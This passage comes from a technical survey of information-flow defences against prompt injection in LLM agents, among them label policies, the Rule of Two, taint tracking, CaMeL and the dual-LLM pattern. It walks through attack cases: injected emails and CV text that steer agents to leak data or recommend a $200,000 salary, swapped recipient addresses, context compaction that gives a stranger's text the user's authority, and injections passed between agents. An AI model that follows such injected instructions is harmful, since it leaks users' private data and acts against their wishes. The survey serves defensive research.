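- **Permitted readers:** a tool call that sends data out may go ahead only if everyone who will receive the data is allowed to read it. If S is the set of permitted readers and R the set of recipients, the condition is R ⊆ S.

The permitted-readers policy limits the damage from prompt injection, because confidential data can only reach people who may read it anyway. It does not prevent prompt injection, so an injected email could still lead the agent to delete files or send nonsense to colleagues. The policy also has to cover some tools that seem only to read, since a search query or a web address can carry data to whoever runs the site. Microsoft suggests that tools that read from the open internet could run automatically only when all their arguments are public.

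The trusted-action policy prevents injected text from triggering consequential calls if the labels are right. On its own, it allows the agent to send confidential data to anyone if the conversation is trusted. Costa and colleagues assume that such a release is intentional, because no outsider could have caused it. The technical term is robust declassification, declassification being the deliberate release of confidential data to more readers.

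This assumption is reasonable for attacks but weaker for accidents. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that models also make mistakes when all the data is trusted, with similar consequences. If Alex's company treats mail from colleagues as trusted, the trusted-action policy lets the sales figures go to Marco.

A system can require both conditions or accept either one. Microsoft's sample policy for messages in Teams, its workplace chat service, allows a message if the conversation is trusted or if all the recipients may read the content. Otherwise, the system asks the user. The table applies these options to an agent that is about to post publicly, assuming a public post counts as a consequential action.

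| Label of the conversation | Trusted action only | Permitted readers only | Both required | Either sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trusted, public | allows | allows | allows | allows |
| untrusted, public | blocks | allows | blocks | allows |
| trusted, private | allows | blocks | blocks | allows |
| untrusted, private | blocks | blocks | blocks | asks the user |

The GitHub attack is in the last row, so either policy would have stopped it. The trusted-action policy would also stop the agent from answering a stranger's bug report, even though the answer contains nothing private. The permitted-readers policy allows the answer, but it would also let an injection make the agent post abuse in the user's name. Allowing any action that satisfies either policy keeps the agent most useful, but it doesn't prevent accidental leaks from a trusted conversation, so it would not have stopped the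 reply to Marco if both emails were trusted.

For the GitHub case, Microsoft describes a policy that stops public posts only in the last row. An agent that works only with public repositories, or only with private ones, can finish without interruption. The policy is more permissive than the one-repository rule because it lets the agent combine several private repositories in one session. However, the labels "public" and "private", unlike reader sets, can't distinguish two private repositories with different members, so the policy would let data move from one to the other.

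### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Tracking labels requires changes to the tools and to the program that runs the agent. People who connect ready-made tools to an assistant usually can't make those changes, but they can choose which tools to combine. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) advises them never to give one agent all three of these abilities: accessing private data, reading untrusted content and communicating externally.

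This turns the last row of the table into a rule about an agent's abilities. It needs no labels, because any agent that can read a stranger's text counts as having already read some. It therefore rules out even runs in which the agent would never have opened a stranger's message. The rule is aimed at theft by attackers and does not prevent accidents. An agent that reads only trusted colleagues' mail has just two of the three abilities, but it could still send Marco the figures.

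Willison considers external communication the easiest of the three to restrict. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which became available in June 2026, does this by limiting outgoing network requests. Injected text can still reach the model and distort its answers, but attackers have a harder time getting data out. OpenAI's head of security recommends the mode for people at elevated risk and accepts that it makes ChatGPT less useful.

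Better models might make the rule less necessary. In August 2026, Anthropic published tests of Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most requests for the user's approval with an automatic check. None of the 720 injection attempts against three Anthropic models succeeded. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could stop an attack in which the agent follows a software package's instructions to run a second package that steals data. Running another package is a normal step in setting up software, so the request looks legitimate. Even if the 720 attempts were independent and typical of real attacks, the result would be compatible with a true success rate of about 0.4%, and an attacker can try many times.

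Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) adapts the trifecta for developers. It lists three properties and allows an agent at most two of them in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy input.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three properties in a single session, the agent needs supervision by a person or through another reliable check. Property C is broader than Willison's third element because it also includes actions such as deleting a file or making a purchase.

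Meta shows how a hypothetical mail assistant could comply. It could drop A by reading mail only from trusted senders, or drop B by running in a test environment with no real data. It could drop C by writing only to trusted recipients or having a person check each draft. An agent may also switch combinations during a session. For example, it could browse the web first and then gain access to internal systems, provided it permanently loses the ability to communicate externally. As with labels, what the agent may do depends on what has already happened in the session.

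Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, objected to Meta's description of A (reading strangers' text) and C (being able to change things) as a safe pair. An agent with both may do harm even without access to private data, for instance by defacing a public website. The trusted-action policy covers this case because it blocks consequential calls from an untrusted conversation whether or not private data is involved.

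Meta presents its rule as a supplement to other security measures and warns that users may approve requests blindly. A study that Anthropic published with the auto mode tests suggests this is common. Researchers replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused it. An agent that has all three properties and relies on human approval is therefore much less safe than one that lacks at least one of them.

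### How one document restricts the rest of the run

A join can make a label stricter but never looser. Once an agent has read one untrusted document, its conversation remains untrusted, and each private document it reads can only reduce the number of permitted readers.

Both policies can block a legitimate request, as the Project X task shows. The user asks the agent to summarize recent emails and send the summary to the manager. Anyone can email the user, so the text of the messages is untrusted, and the trusted-action policy blocks the summary. If the permitted readers of an email are its sender and recipients, the permitted-readers policy blocks it too, unless the manager received all the messages. The permitted-readers policy would rightly stop the agent from sending the manager a confidential note from the personnel department, but here it stops the whole task, even though there is no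 attack and the user explicitly asked for the summary to be sent.

A 1977 MITRE report described this problem. Under its low-water mark policy, a program's integrity level drops to that of the least trusted data it has read, just as a conversation's does in the labelled loop. The report warns of "rather disagreeable behavior", in which a program can lose the right to modify files it needs for its work and can recover only by being restarted. The equivalent for an AI agent is a new session with an empty context, without the information it had gathered.

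The report also considers a ring policy, which lets a program read anything and keep its privileges but makes it responsible for checking what it reads. An agent with only an allow-list is in much the same position, and prompt injection works because models don't do this checking reliably. A third policy, strict integrity, forbids a program from reading anything less trusted than itself.

GitHub's filter for issues and comments is close to strict integrity. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes five levels of trust, from code that maintainers have merged into the project down to text from blocked users. An agent restricted to merged code never reads unreviewed text from outsiders, so nothing it reads can lower its integrity. But the filter cannot prevent leaks between repositories, because the system the article describes records confidentiality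 labels without enforcing them.

Costa and colleagues measured how much simple labelling reduced task completion on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The table shows the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack.

| Tasks | Without policy checks | With policy checks |
|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% |

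The checks stopped all 152 injections that succeeded without them. But they also stopped more than half of the office, banking and Slack tasks that the agent could otherwise complete. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and the checks block the payment once the agent has read the file. The travel tasks were unaffected because many of them need only tools that the policy allows in an untrusted conversation as long as no confidential data leaks, and no such data leaked.

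These losses depend partly on how Costa and colleagues labelled the data. They treated a field as untrusted everywhere if any attack in the benchmark used it, so the body of every email was untrusted, even in emails from the user's manager. A company that can verify its own employees' emails could label more of them as trusted, which could let its agent complete more tasks.

The full version of FIDES avoids some of the losses by keeping untrusted results out of the conversation where it can, but the agent's choice of steps also matters. In one Slack task, the model requested a list of all channels although the user had already named the right one, and this call lowered the integrity of the conversation.

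## Can labels follow data through a language model?

Taint tracking can be precise in ordinary software because the source code names the inputs of every operation. If a program computes `total = price + tax` and then `note = greeting`, marking `tax` as private makes `total` private and leaves `note` public. Branches need more care, since a program that sends a reminder only when a balance is low reveals something about the balance even if the reminder never mentions it. The usual solution, which *SPA* (2026) applies to agents' plans, is to give every step inside a branch the label of the branch's condition.

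A language model has no such structure. It computes each new token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens before it, so any part of the input can influence any part of the output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls label propagation through language models an open problem and concludes that, for now, a system can only assume the output depends on every input. The labelled agent loop follows this rule, which Costa and colleagues describe as sound but possibly too conservative. The rule accounts for every possible influence, but it gives many outputs a stricter label than they need. Researchers call this over-tainting or label creep, and it is a large part of why policy checks stopped so many legitimate AgentDojo tasks.

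Better tracking could recover only some of those tasks. The Project X summary consists of text from emails, so even a perfect tracker would label it untrusted. Better tracking helps when the agent has read something it didn't use, like the list of Slack channels. A design can also avoid the problem by hiding untrusted text from the model that plans.

Several systems estimate which inputs affected the model's output. If a system removes the other inputs and runs the model again, a wrong estimate makes the answer worse. If it leaves them in and drops only their labels, a wrong estimate can let an attack or a leak through.

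### Running the model again without the unused data

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, take the first approach. In one of their examples, a user asks how many people live in New York City. A web search returns a trusted page that gives 8.4 million and an untrusted page that gives about 8 million. Under the usual rule the answer is untrusted, although the trusted page would have been enough. Their system handles the question like this:

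1. It runs the model on all the documents and records the answer.
2. It selects the documents that a more permissive label would allow, here only the trusted page, and measures how likely the model finds the same answer given those documents alone.
3. If the answer remains nearly as likely, the system accepts the more permissive label.
4. It runs the model again on the selected documents and returns the new answer with the new label.

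The test in the third step is

```
U(y | x, C) − U(y | x, C′) ≤ λ
```

where x is the prompt, y the first answer, C the full set of documents and C′ the selection. U is the negative of perplexity, a measure of how surprising the model finds a text, and λ is the tolerance.

The fourth step provides a deterministic guarantee that the final answer neither copies from the excluded documents nor obeys instructions in them, because the model writes it without those documents in its input. An injection can still distort the estimate, but the result is a poorer answer or an unnecessarily strict label. An attacker could try to cause the strict label by adding distracting text. The excluded documents also influence the choice of what to exclude, so in principle someone who sees whether an answer goes out could learn a little about them.

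Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method with two sizes of Llama 2 (2023). The first test spread personal records over 14 documents, each with its own label, giving 16,384 possible combinations. The system found exactly the right labels for 85.94% of the questions, while asking the model which documents it had used found them for at most 12.70%. In the second test, on news articles, 647 of 3,465 questions allowed a more permissive label. With the smaller model, the system found that label for 57% of them. In about 23% of the cases where it loosened a label, it had dropped an article that the answer needed. In the third test, the system improved the label in 17 of the 20 agent conversations where improvement was possible with the smaller model, and in 19 with the larger one.

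This takes extra model calls, and the number grows with the variety of labels. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that a system can skip the search if it knows in advance which label the output needs, because it can then retrieve only documents that qualify. The search is most useful for text whose later use is undecided, such as an email that someone may forward. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) notes that the system Siddiqui and colleagues built computes labels but does not enforce a policy.

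*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds enforcement. Before each response or tool call, a screener marks the parts of the conversation that the next step needs. The system redacts the rest, so the next step carries only the labels of what remains. If those labels violate the policy, the system asks the user. The screener is either a second language model that acts as a judge or a small neural network that works from attention scores, which estimate how much more surprising the output would be without a given input token. Both versions assess the whole conversation in one pass, whereas Zhong and colleagues estimate that the method of Siddiqui and colleagues would need 16 to 64 extra model calls for a typical set of four to six security levels.

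RTBAS stopped every AgentDojo attack that violated its policies and reduced task completion under attack by about 2%. In all but one task on a separate test of accidental leaks, it ran the same calls without asking the user that a screener with perfect knowledge would have. It still has to ask when a call really does depend on untrusted or private data. For example, if a user tells the agent to look up a recipe for lamingtons and buy the special ingredients, the shopping list has to come from the website. Protection then depends on whether the user reads the confirmation request.

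The attention scores are only a rough guide to which inputs influenced a tool call. Zhong and colleagues examined 3,424 pairs of inputs and tool calls. Where the call depended on the input, 14% of the scores in GPT-4o runs and 44% in Claude runs fell below 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. A system that used these scores only to drop labels would miss many influences. RTBAS also redacts whatever text the screener overlooks, so the agent may fail at its task, but the redacted text can't influence the call.

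### Measuring influence while the data stays in view

Other researchers replace the yes-or-no label with a quantity. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) sorts the outputs of model calls into five levels according to how much of the input survives, from nothing to a word-for-word copy. *GIF* (Geometric Information Flow), by Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), calculates the flow from the model's internals.

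A model first converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. GIF considers small random changes to the embeddings of one passage and works out how much they shift the probabilities of the next token. If the probabilities barely move, the passage has little influence. More exactly, let U be a random change with variance τ in each direction and Y the next token. The flow is the mutual information I(U; Y), which measures how much one can learn about U by seeing Y. Computing it exactly would take too long, so Štorek and colleagues prove an upper bound:

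```
I(U; Y) ≤ ½ log det(Id + τM) + o(τ)
```

Id is the identity matrix, and M describes how strongly a change in each direction moves the output probabilities. The last term becomes negligible compared with τ as the changes shrink. The proof checker Lean has confirmed the proof, which assumes that the model behaves smoothly near the prompt.

In the main example, an agent screens job applicants who need five years' experience in Python and machine learning. One CV shows two years of JavaScript and contains an instruction to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000, which the agent follows. GIF attributes 82 bits of influence on the recommendation to the injected instruction, 27 to the employer's criteria and 16 to the remaining text. In another example, an agent turns private notes into a public comment that includes a neighbour's name but not the address. GIF measures no flow from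 the address, so a system could release the comment without treating the address as leaked.

The proof covers much less than the sound rule does, because it concerns only tiny changes to the existing text, while an attacker can replace whole sentences. A passage with almost no measured influence might have changed the agent's decision completely if its content had been different. Štorek and colleagues consider a guarantee over all possible texts too strong for language models, because any token may slightly affect any later one. Their software also estimates the bound by random sampling, so even the local guarantee holds only with a chosen probability. To save time, the software can run the calculation on a small substitute model. Using a substitute with 0.6 billion parameters changed the detection scores by less than one percentage point, even for a model 200 times larger. However, the proof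 then applies to the substitute and not to the model that runs the agent.

GIF is clearly better than attention at finding suspicious influence. Štorek and colleagues ranked input tokens by influence and measured how many of the top ones came from injected or private text. The table gives the chance, averaged over six models, that a run with a violation scores higher than one without. Guessing would give 0.50.

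| Benchmark | Top tokens examined | GIF | Attention scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (injection) | 5 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| AgentDojo (injection) | 50 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| MSB (injection through tools) | 5 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| MSB (injection through tools) | 50 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| AgentDAM (privacy on websites) | 5 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| AgentDAM (privacy on websites) | 50 | 0.75 | 0.57 |

The scoring program already knew which tokens were injected or private, so these figures measure the quality of the ranking rather than the performance of a finished defence. The privacy results are noticeably weaker. The attention column tests only the signal behind one of RTBAS's screeners and leaves out the redaction that makes that screener's mistakes less dangerous.

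A high score doesn't show that an influence is harmful, so something still has to judge whether it is. Štorek and colleagues gave a language model the proposed call and the one to three most influential passages. This worked about as well as showing it the whole run, or better. With a single passage, it used 63–73% fewer tokens on the two injection benchmarks, where an open model with 8 billion parameters matched GPT-5.5 at less than an eightieth of the cost. But a language model that reads the attacker's text now makes the final decision, and information-flow control was supposed to remove that weakness.

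### Auditing paraphrase and decisions after the run

Injected text can reach a tool call in a new wording, or determine which call the agent makes without appearing in it. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces NeuroTaint, which looks for both kinds of influence in the log of a finished run. For each sensitive call, it first checks whether the arguments copy, partly copy or paraphrase text from untrusted sources, detecting paraphrase by comparing numerical representations of meaning. If it finds no match, it replaces the source with a neutral placeholder and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the call. It also saves labels with memory entries, so it can connect a document from one session to a report written days later.

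Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. Half of the scenarios had a real flow from an untrusted source to a sensitive call. NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms. A baseline modeled on FIDES, Costa and colleagues' system, found 108 and raised 106 false alarms, hardly better than guessing. Ten of NeuroTaint's 13 misses involved content that had been reworded or had passed through memory. Most of its false alarms came from outputs that were on the same topic as the source or that the model could have written from general knowledge.

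Over-tainting would explain the baseline's false alarms but not its 92 misses, because a rule that taints everything after an untrusted read should miss very little within a session. Forty of the misses come from four of the 20 frameworks, in which the baseline flagged nothing at all. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the labelled loop that Costa and colleagues designed. The two systems scored almost the same on InjecAgent, an older benchmark that tests only whether the agent did something unsafe. Independent evidence is scarce, and *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found no benchmark in its catalogue that evaluates the complete chain from source to outcome.

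NeuroTaint offers no deterministic guarantee, because its results depend on similarity thresholds and a model's estimate of what the agent would have done. It also runs too late to block a call. It is better suited to investigating incidents and finding flows that a policy should cover.

### Separate labels for each argument

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a named landlord the amount on this month's bill. The recipient comes from the user and the amount from an email. If the whole conversation has one label, the email makes both untrusted. Separate labels would let a policy require a trusted recipient but accept an untrusted amount up to some limit.

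*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) records origins at this level. Before a tool runs, PACE freezes the call and compares each argument with the values seen so far. If an argument matches an earlier value, PACE links it to that value's origin. Otherwise, it records a new value. Memory entries and fields in a tool's output also have their own origins. PACE also searches for protected values in a fixed set of encodings, but it misses a secret that the model has paraphrased, translated or split into pieces.

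The origins of the arguments don't show why the agent made the call. An injection could cause the agent to pay the right landlord at the wrong time, and every argument might still look trustworthy. PACE's data-flow check doesn't cover influence on decisions. For that, PACE relies on a second check that compares the call's effects with what the user's request authorised.

On eight benchmarks, PACE had the lowest attack success in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in 14. It reduced ordinary task performance by at most three percentage points. When Li and colleagues tested the components on 1,167 cases, most of the security gain came from the second check, which is more like Progent's conditions on arguments than like taint tracking. A search for attacks adapted to PACE failed on all 30 targets outside the user's authorisation, but with so small a sample, the true success rate could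 still be nearly 10%.

Li and colleagues prove that PACE cuts every unsafe path in its records, provided the final call preserves the cut. The version they tested lacks the full guarantee because it can restore a call that the data-flow check blocked, or repair a call and send it without checking it again. In both versions, the proof doesn't cover flows missing from the records.

### Labels in memory and after compaction

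Labels have to last as long as the data. *MemLineage* (2026) notes that FIDES erases its labels at the end of each run. MemLineage instead attaches labels to the memory entries, so text from outside is still marked that way in a later session. The paper also warns that NeuroTaint's stored labels have no cryptographic protection. An attacker who can write to the memory store could mark a malicious entry as trusted.

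Long sessions create a similar problem even without a separate memory. When a conversation approaches the model's length limit, the agent program has a model summarise the earlier turns and continues from the summary, a process called compaction. Under the usual rule, the summary receives the join of all the labels in the conversation, so it is as restricted as the text it replaces. But many agents mark text only by its role in the conversation, such as "user" or "tool". *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,108 automatic compactions in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Each time, the program inserted the summary as a message from the user, so a stranger's text could acquire the user's authority.

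To measure the consequences, Fei and colleagues used Progent, which derives its policy from the user's request. They had it write a new policy for each request, because the agent completed 68% of later tasks that way and only 12% with the first policy frozen. In one example, a user asks about spending in March, and a transaction record contains an instruction to pay the attacker. Progent blocks the transfer because answering the question doesn't require one. After compaction, the summary lists the blocked transfer as unfinished work, and the next policy allows it.

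The attack can work without an injected instruction. In another test, the user had stated which account should receive the rent, and the attacker supplied a notice with a different account number. Policies based on the user's own words never allowed payment to the attacker's account, but policies based on a leading model's summary allowed it in 91% of cases with one policy-writing model and 59% with another.

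Better summaries can't fully solve this. Let p_L be the probability that a policy allows the value in a record from a legitimate source, and p_A the probability that it allows the value in a forged one. Fei and colleagues prove that, for any system that sees only text and not who wrote it,

```
p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)
```

The right-hand side is the total variation distance between the texts the system receives in the two cases. It is 0 if they are statistically identical and 1 if one can always tell them apart. The system therefore lets a perfect imitation through exactly as often as a genuine text. This explains why leading models' summaries often flagged injected instructions, which ordinary records don't contain, but rarely flagged a false account number.

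The proposed remedy is to give the agent and the policy writer different inputs. The agent reads the summary, while the policy writer receives only the user's messages. The program authenticates these messages with a cryptographic code when they arrive and preserves them word for word through compaction. If a message is missing, altered or out of order, the policy allows no calls. An attacker can therefore block the agent's work but cannot shape the policy through the summary. In 40 AgentDojo runs with attacks, no attacker action succeeded, and eight attacks designed against the gate also failed.

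The guarantee covers only what the user wrote, and text the user pastes into a message counts as the user's own. If the user tells the agent to pay whatever account is on the bill, the gate cannot distinguish a real bill from a good forgery. To tell them apart, the system has to authenticate the bill's source.

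## How can an agent plan before it reads untrusted data?

In the labelled agent loop, one untrusted email taints every later tool call, because the same model reads the email and chooses the calls. But the user's request often determines the steps. For example, an agent asked to send the manager a summary of the emails on Project X has to fetch the emails, summarise them and send one message, whatever the emails contain. One model could choose these steps before it sees any untrusted data, and another model could read the emails.

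### The dual-LLM pattern

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed this division of work. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. A controller, which is an ordinary program, runs the tools and stores their results under variable names. For a request to summarise the latest email, the pattern works like this:

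1. The privileged model asks for the latest email. The controller fetches it and stores it as `$VAR1`.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
3. The controller tells the privileged model only that the summary is ready.
4. The privileged model asks the controller to show `$VAR2` to the user, and the controller fills in the text.

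If the email contains an order to forward the inbox, the quarantined model may try to follow it, but it can only write text. The privileged model sees only the variable names, so the order can't affect its next request. The controller has to hide both the email and its summary from the privileged model, because a summary can repeat an injection. Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model only sorts text into a fixed set of categories, because the controller can check that the answer is one of them before passing it on.

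Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. Attackers can also still manipulate the user. For example, an injected email could make the quarantined model output private data encoded as a meaningless-looking string, with instructions to paste it into a website to see a funny picture. Displaying an image can also send data to whoever hosts it, so the assistant should load images only from approved sites. The pattern offers no protection if the user pastes untrusted text into the request.

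### A planner that reads only trusted results

Hiding every result from the planner is stricter than necessary, since some results come from people the user trusts. Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao (2024), in *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, use integrity labels to decide which results the planner may read. Their design has three parts:

- The planner is a language model that writes one step at a time in a fixed format. Each step names a tool or model to run and its input data. The input can refer to an earlier result by number without including its text.
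- The executor is ordinary code. It runs only the tool or model named in the step, on only the data listed there.
- The security monitor stores the results and gives each one the join of its inputs' labels. It shows the planner only trusted results.

In one example, a user asks the agent to read emails about budgets and notify the manager if any budget exceeds $1,000. The search returns two emails from colleagues, reporting budgets of $724 and $1,024, and one from an outsider, containing an order to send all the budgets to an outside address. The monitor checks each email separately, so the planner reads the colleagues' figures and notifies the manager without seeing the order. In the original dual-LLM pattern, the quarantined model would have had to compare the figures, and the outsider's email could have influenced its answer.

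Wu and colleagues prove that untrusted data cannot influence the steps. Let q be the user's request, π any sequence of steps, and Q₁ and Q₂ two collections of data that differ only in their untrusted parts. Then

```
Pr[π | q, Q₁] = Pr[π | q, Q₂]
```

An attacker can't change the probability of any sequence of steps by writing something in the untrusted data. The proof assumes that any untrusted input could completely corrupt a model, so the result doesn't depend on how well the model resists injections, but it does depend on correct labels. For example, if an attacker takes over a trusted colleague's email account, the planner will read the attacker's messages.

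On the InjecAgent benchmark, none of the attacks succeeded against this design with any of four models from 2023 and 2024. Against an ordinary agent using GPT-4 Turbo, 28.7% of the basic attacks and 44.5% of a strengthened version succeeded. The attacks on the design failed because Wu and colleagues labelled every tool result untrusted, so the design kept them all from the planner. With GPT-4 Turbo, the design also did at least as well as the ordinary agent on each of three sets of ordinary tool-use tasks. With the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, it did better on one set, equally well on another and worse on the third (60% correct, compared with 80% for the ordinary agent).

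### The right plan with the wrong address

The theorem covers the steps but not the data that passes through them, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may still influence that data. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes an example of this danger from the Google DeepMind paper that introduced CaMeL. A user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes.

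The privileged model correctly plans to find the notes, extract the document's name and the recipient's address, fetch the document and send it. But the quarantined model does the extracting, so an attacker who can write in the notes can inject an instruction that makes it return the attacker's address. The controller then follows the correct plan and sends the document to the attacker. A false address in the notes could have the same effect without an injected instruction. If the attacker also changes the document's name, they can choose which file to receive.

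In Wu and colleagues' design, the extracted address would have an untrusted label. But the monitor uses labels only to decide what the planner may read, so the executor would still send the document.

### CaMeL: a plan written as a program

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, also checks the values that tools receive. It keeps the two models of the dual-LLM pattern, but the privileged model writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted version of Python that excludes constructs such as open-ended loops. CaMeL uses Python because language models write it well. A custom interpreter runs the program one operation at a time. The program calls the quarantined model as a function that takes a question and some text and returns a value of a specified type, such as an email address.

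Because the plan is ordinary code, the interpreter can track each value separately. The quarantined model is the only part it can't trace, so it treats that model's answer as derived from everything in the model's prompt.

According to Nikolaou and colleagues, whose checker CaMeLoT builds on CaMeL, the interpreter keeps two records for each value: *Sources*, where the value came from, and *Readers*, who may read it. CaMeL calls these records capabilities. They correspond to the agent loop's integrity and confidentiality labels, but each variable has its own. Before a tool call, the interpreter runs that tool's policy, a short Python function that receives the arguments with their capabilities and returns a decision and a reason. For example, the policy for changing a bank password allows the call only if the new password comes from a trusted source.

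This way of planning requires good tool documentation, because the privileged model has to write code that processes a tool's output before seeing any of that output. An ordinary agent can look at the output and adapt. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) had to add the output format to every tool description in two benchmarks before CaMeL agents could do reasonably well on them.

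The division can also improve privacy. Extracting a value is easier than writing a plan, so the quarantined model can be smaller and might run on the user's own computer. The company that hosts the privileged model would then see the user's request but none of the user's mail.

### Finding Bob's address

Willison explains the checks with a simpler task, in which the user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send Bob a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. In simplified notation, the program has three lines:

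```
email   = get_last_email()
address = ask_quarantined_model("What is Bob's address?", email)
send_email(to = address, subject = "Meeting", body = "See you tomorrow")
```

The table shows what the interpreter records, assuming that the sender and recipients of an email are the people who may read it.

| Value | Source | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| `email` | Whoever wrote the email | untrusted | Its sender and recipients |
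| `address` | The email, through the quarantined model | untrusted | Its sender and recipients |
| Subject and body | The user's request, through the plan | trusted | Anyone |

The first line runs because the policy always allows the agent to read mail. On the second line, the interpreter accepts only an answer formatted as an email address, which keeps out a paragraph of instructions but not a wrong address.

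At the third line, the policy requires a trusted recipient, but `address` comes from the email, which isn't a trusted source. If the user's settings list it as a known address, the system sends the reminder without asking. Otherwise, it can ask the user to approve the message. The user has to approve even Bob's real address if it isn't listed, because the interpreter tracks where the address came from but doesn't check whether it is correct.

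The subject and body are trusted because the privileged model wrote them before the agent opened the email. In the basic labelled loop of Costa and colleagues, the model would have written them afterwards, so they would be as untrusted as the address. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) added to an email a postscript in which "Bob" asks for a cancellation. An agent running GPT-4o in an ordinary loop sent a cancellation instead of the reminder. The same attack failed against a CaMeL-style agent that wrote its program first.

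A policy also has to specify which arguments must be trusted. Garby and colleagues describe an email tool that requires a trusted subject and body but accepts an untrusted recipient. An attacker could redirect a reminder sent with this tool but not reword it. That might be acceptable for a reminder, but the same policy wouldn't protect Bob's document, because the recipient is what matters there.

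A policy that checks who may read the data in a message can block it even when the recipient is trusted. For example, the user might type Bob's address into the request and ask the agent to send him a summary of an email that Carol wrote only to the user. The policy would stop the message because Bob is not among the permitted readers of Carol's email, just as it held back the reply to Marco.

In the Project X task, if the manager's address comes from the user, separate labels mark only the body of the message as untrusted. A policy that requires only a trusted recipient then allows the agent to send the summary, whereas the trusted-action policy in the labelled loop blocks it.

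### Protecting the steps and protecting the values

CaMeL protects both control flow, meaning which tools run and in what order, and data flow, meaning which values reach those tools. Peters-Gill and colleagues define control-flow integrity as the guarantee that an agent follows only paths in a plan determined by trusted information. CaMeL provides this guarantee even without policies, but its protection of data flow depends on both policies and accurate tracking. Garby and colleagues found flows that CaMeL's interpreter misses.

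| Aim of the attacker's text | Dual-LLM pattern | CaMeL with suitable policies |
|---|---|---|
| Add a step, such as forwarding the inbox | prevents it | prevents it |
| Change the recipient of a planned message | allows it | blocks the message or asks the user |
| Distort a summary that the user reads | allows it | allows it |

Neither design protects the user from what the quarantined model writes. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives the example of a PDF with a hidden instruction to forward the file to an outside address. CaMeL would not follow the instruction, but its summary could repeat it to the user, who might then forward the file.

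Garby and colleagues estimated how many attacks planning alone can stop, using the 144 combinations of user task and attack in AgentDojo's banking section. In 97 of them, the attack needs a tool call or a file that a plan for the user's task would not include. For example, a plan to summarise recent transactions contains no money transfer for an attacker to redirect. In the other 47, the attack could succeed using only what the plan includes, so the agent also needs some control over values.

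The 47 cases are opportunities for an attacker, but the benchmark's attacks succeeded in only three of the 282 runs in this group, even with CaMeL's policies switched off. The attacks may be poor at exploiting a fixed plan, since they were written for ordinary agents. An attacker who knew the plan could concentrate on supplying one false value.

A plan made in advance can still contain branches. For example, an agent might plan to pay a late fee if an invoice is overdue and otherwise do nothing. Whoever writes the invoice can determine whether the agent pays the fee, but cannot make it do anything else. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and do not count it as a violation of control-flow integrity.

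How much protection remains depends on what the branches contain. In one banking task, the user tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. When Garby and colleagues ran this task without policies, the privileged model sometimes wrote a program with a branch for every kind of instruction, each calling a different tool. The text in the file could then trigger any of these tools, and two attacks succeeded even though the agent followed its plan. Planning first gives little protection in such tasks, because the right steps depend on what the file says.

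### When one agent gives another its instructions

The privileged model is safe from injections only if its input is trustworthy. In a system of several agents, that input may come from another agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents, all running GPT-5.2. An orchestrator passed work to a database agent and to a notification agent, which could send email and Slack messages. The user asked the system to send a summary of the job applicants' details to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The database contained an injected instruction to email the details to an outside address.

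The attack didn't change the plans that the database agent and the orchestrator followed, because their privileged models never saw the data. But the orchestrator's program put the summary in its message to the notification agent. That agent's privileged model treated the whole message as a request from its user and added an email to the outsider.

Peters-Gill and colleagues ran the test without policies, but a rule requiring a trusted recipient would probably not have helped. The notification agent received the outsider's address in what it took to be its user's request, so it would have treated the address as trusted.

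They also prove that the problem is general. In any system where one agent calls another as a tool and at least one tool returns untrusted data, some request will let untrusted data shape a plan, provided the agents can handle a reasonable range of requests. This happens even though each agent has control-flow integrity on its own.

The revised design, multi-CaMeL, solves this by having one agent send another a written instruction and, separately, a set of named values. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The values keep their labels, and the receiving agent's privileged model gets only their names, as in the original dual-LLM pattern.

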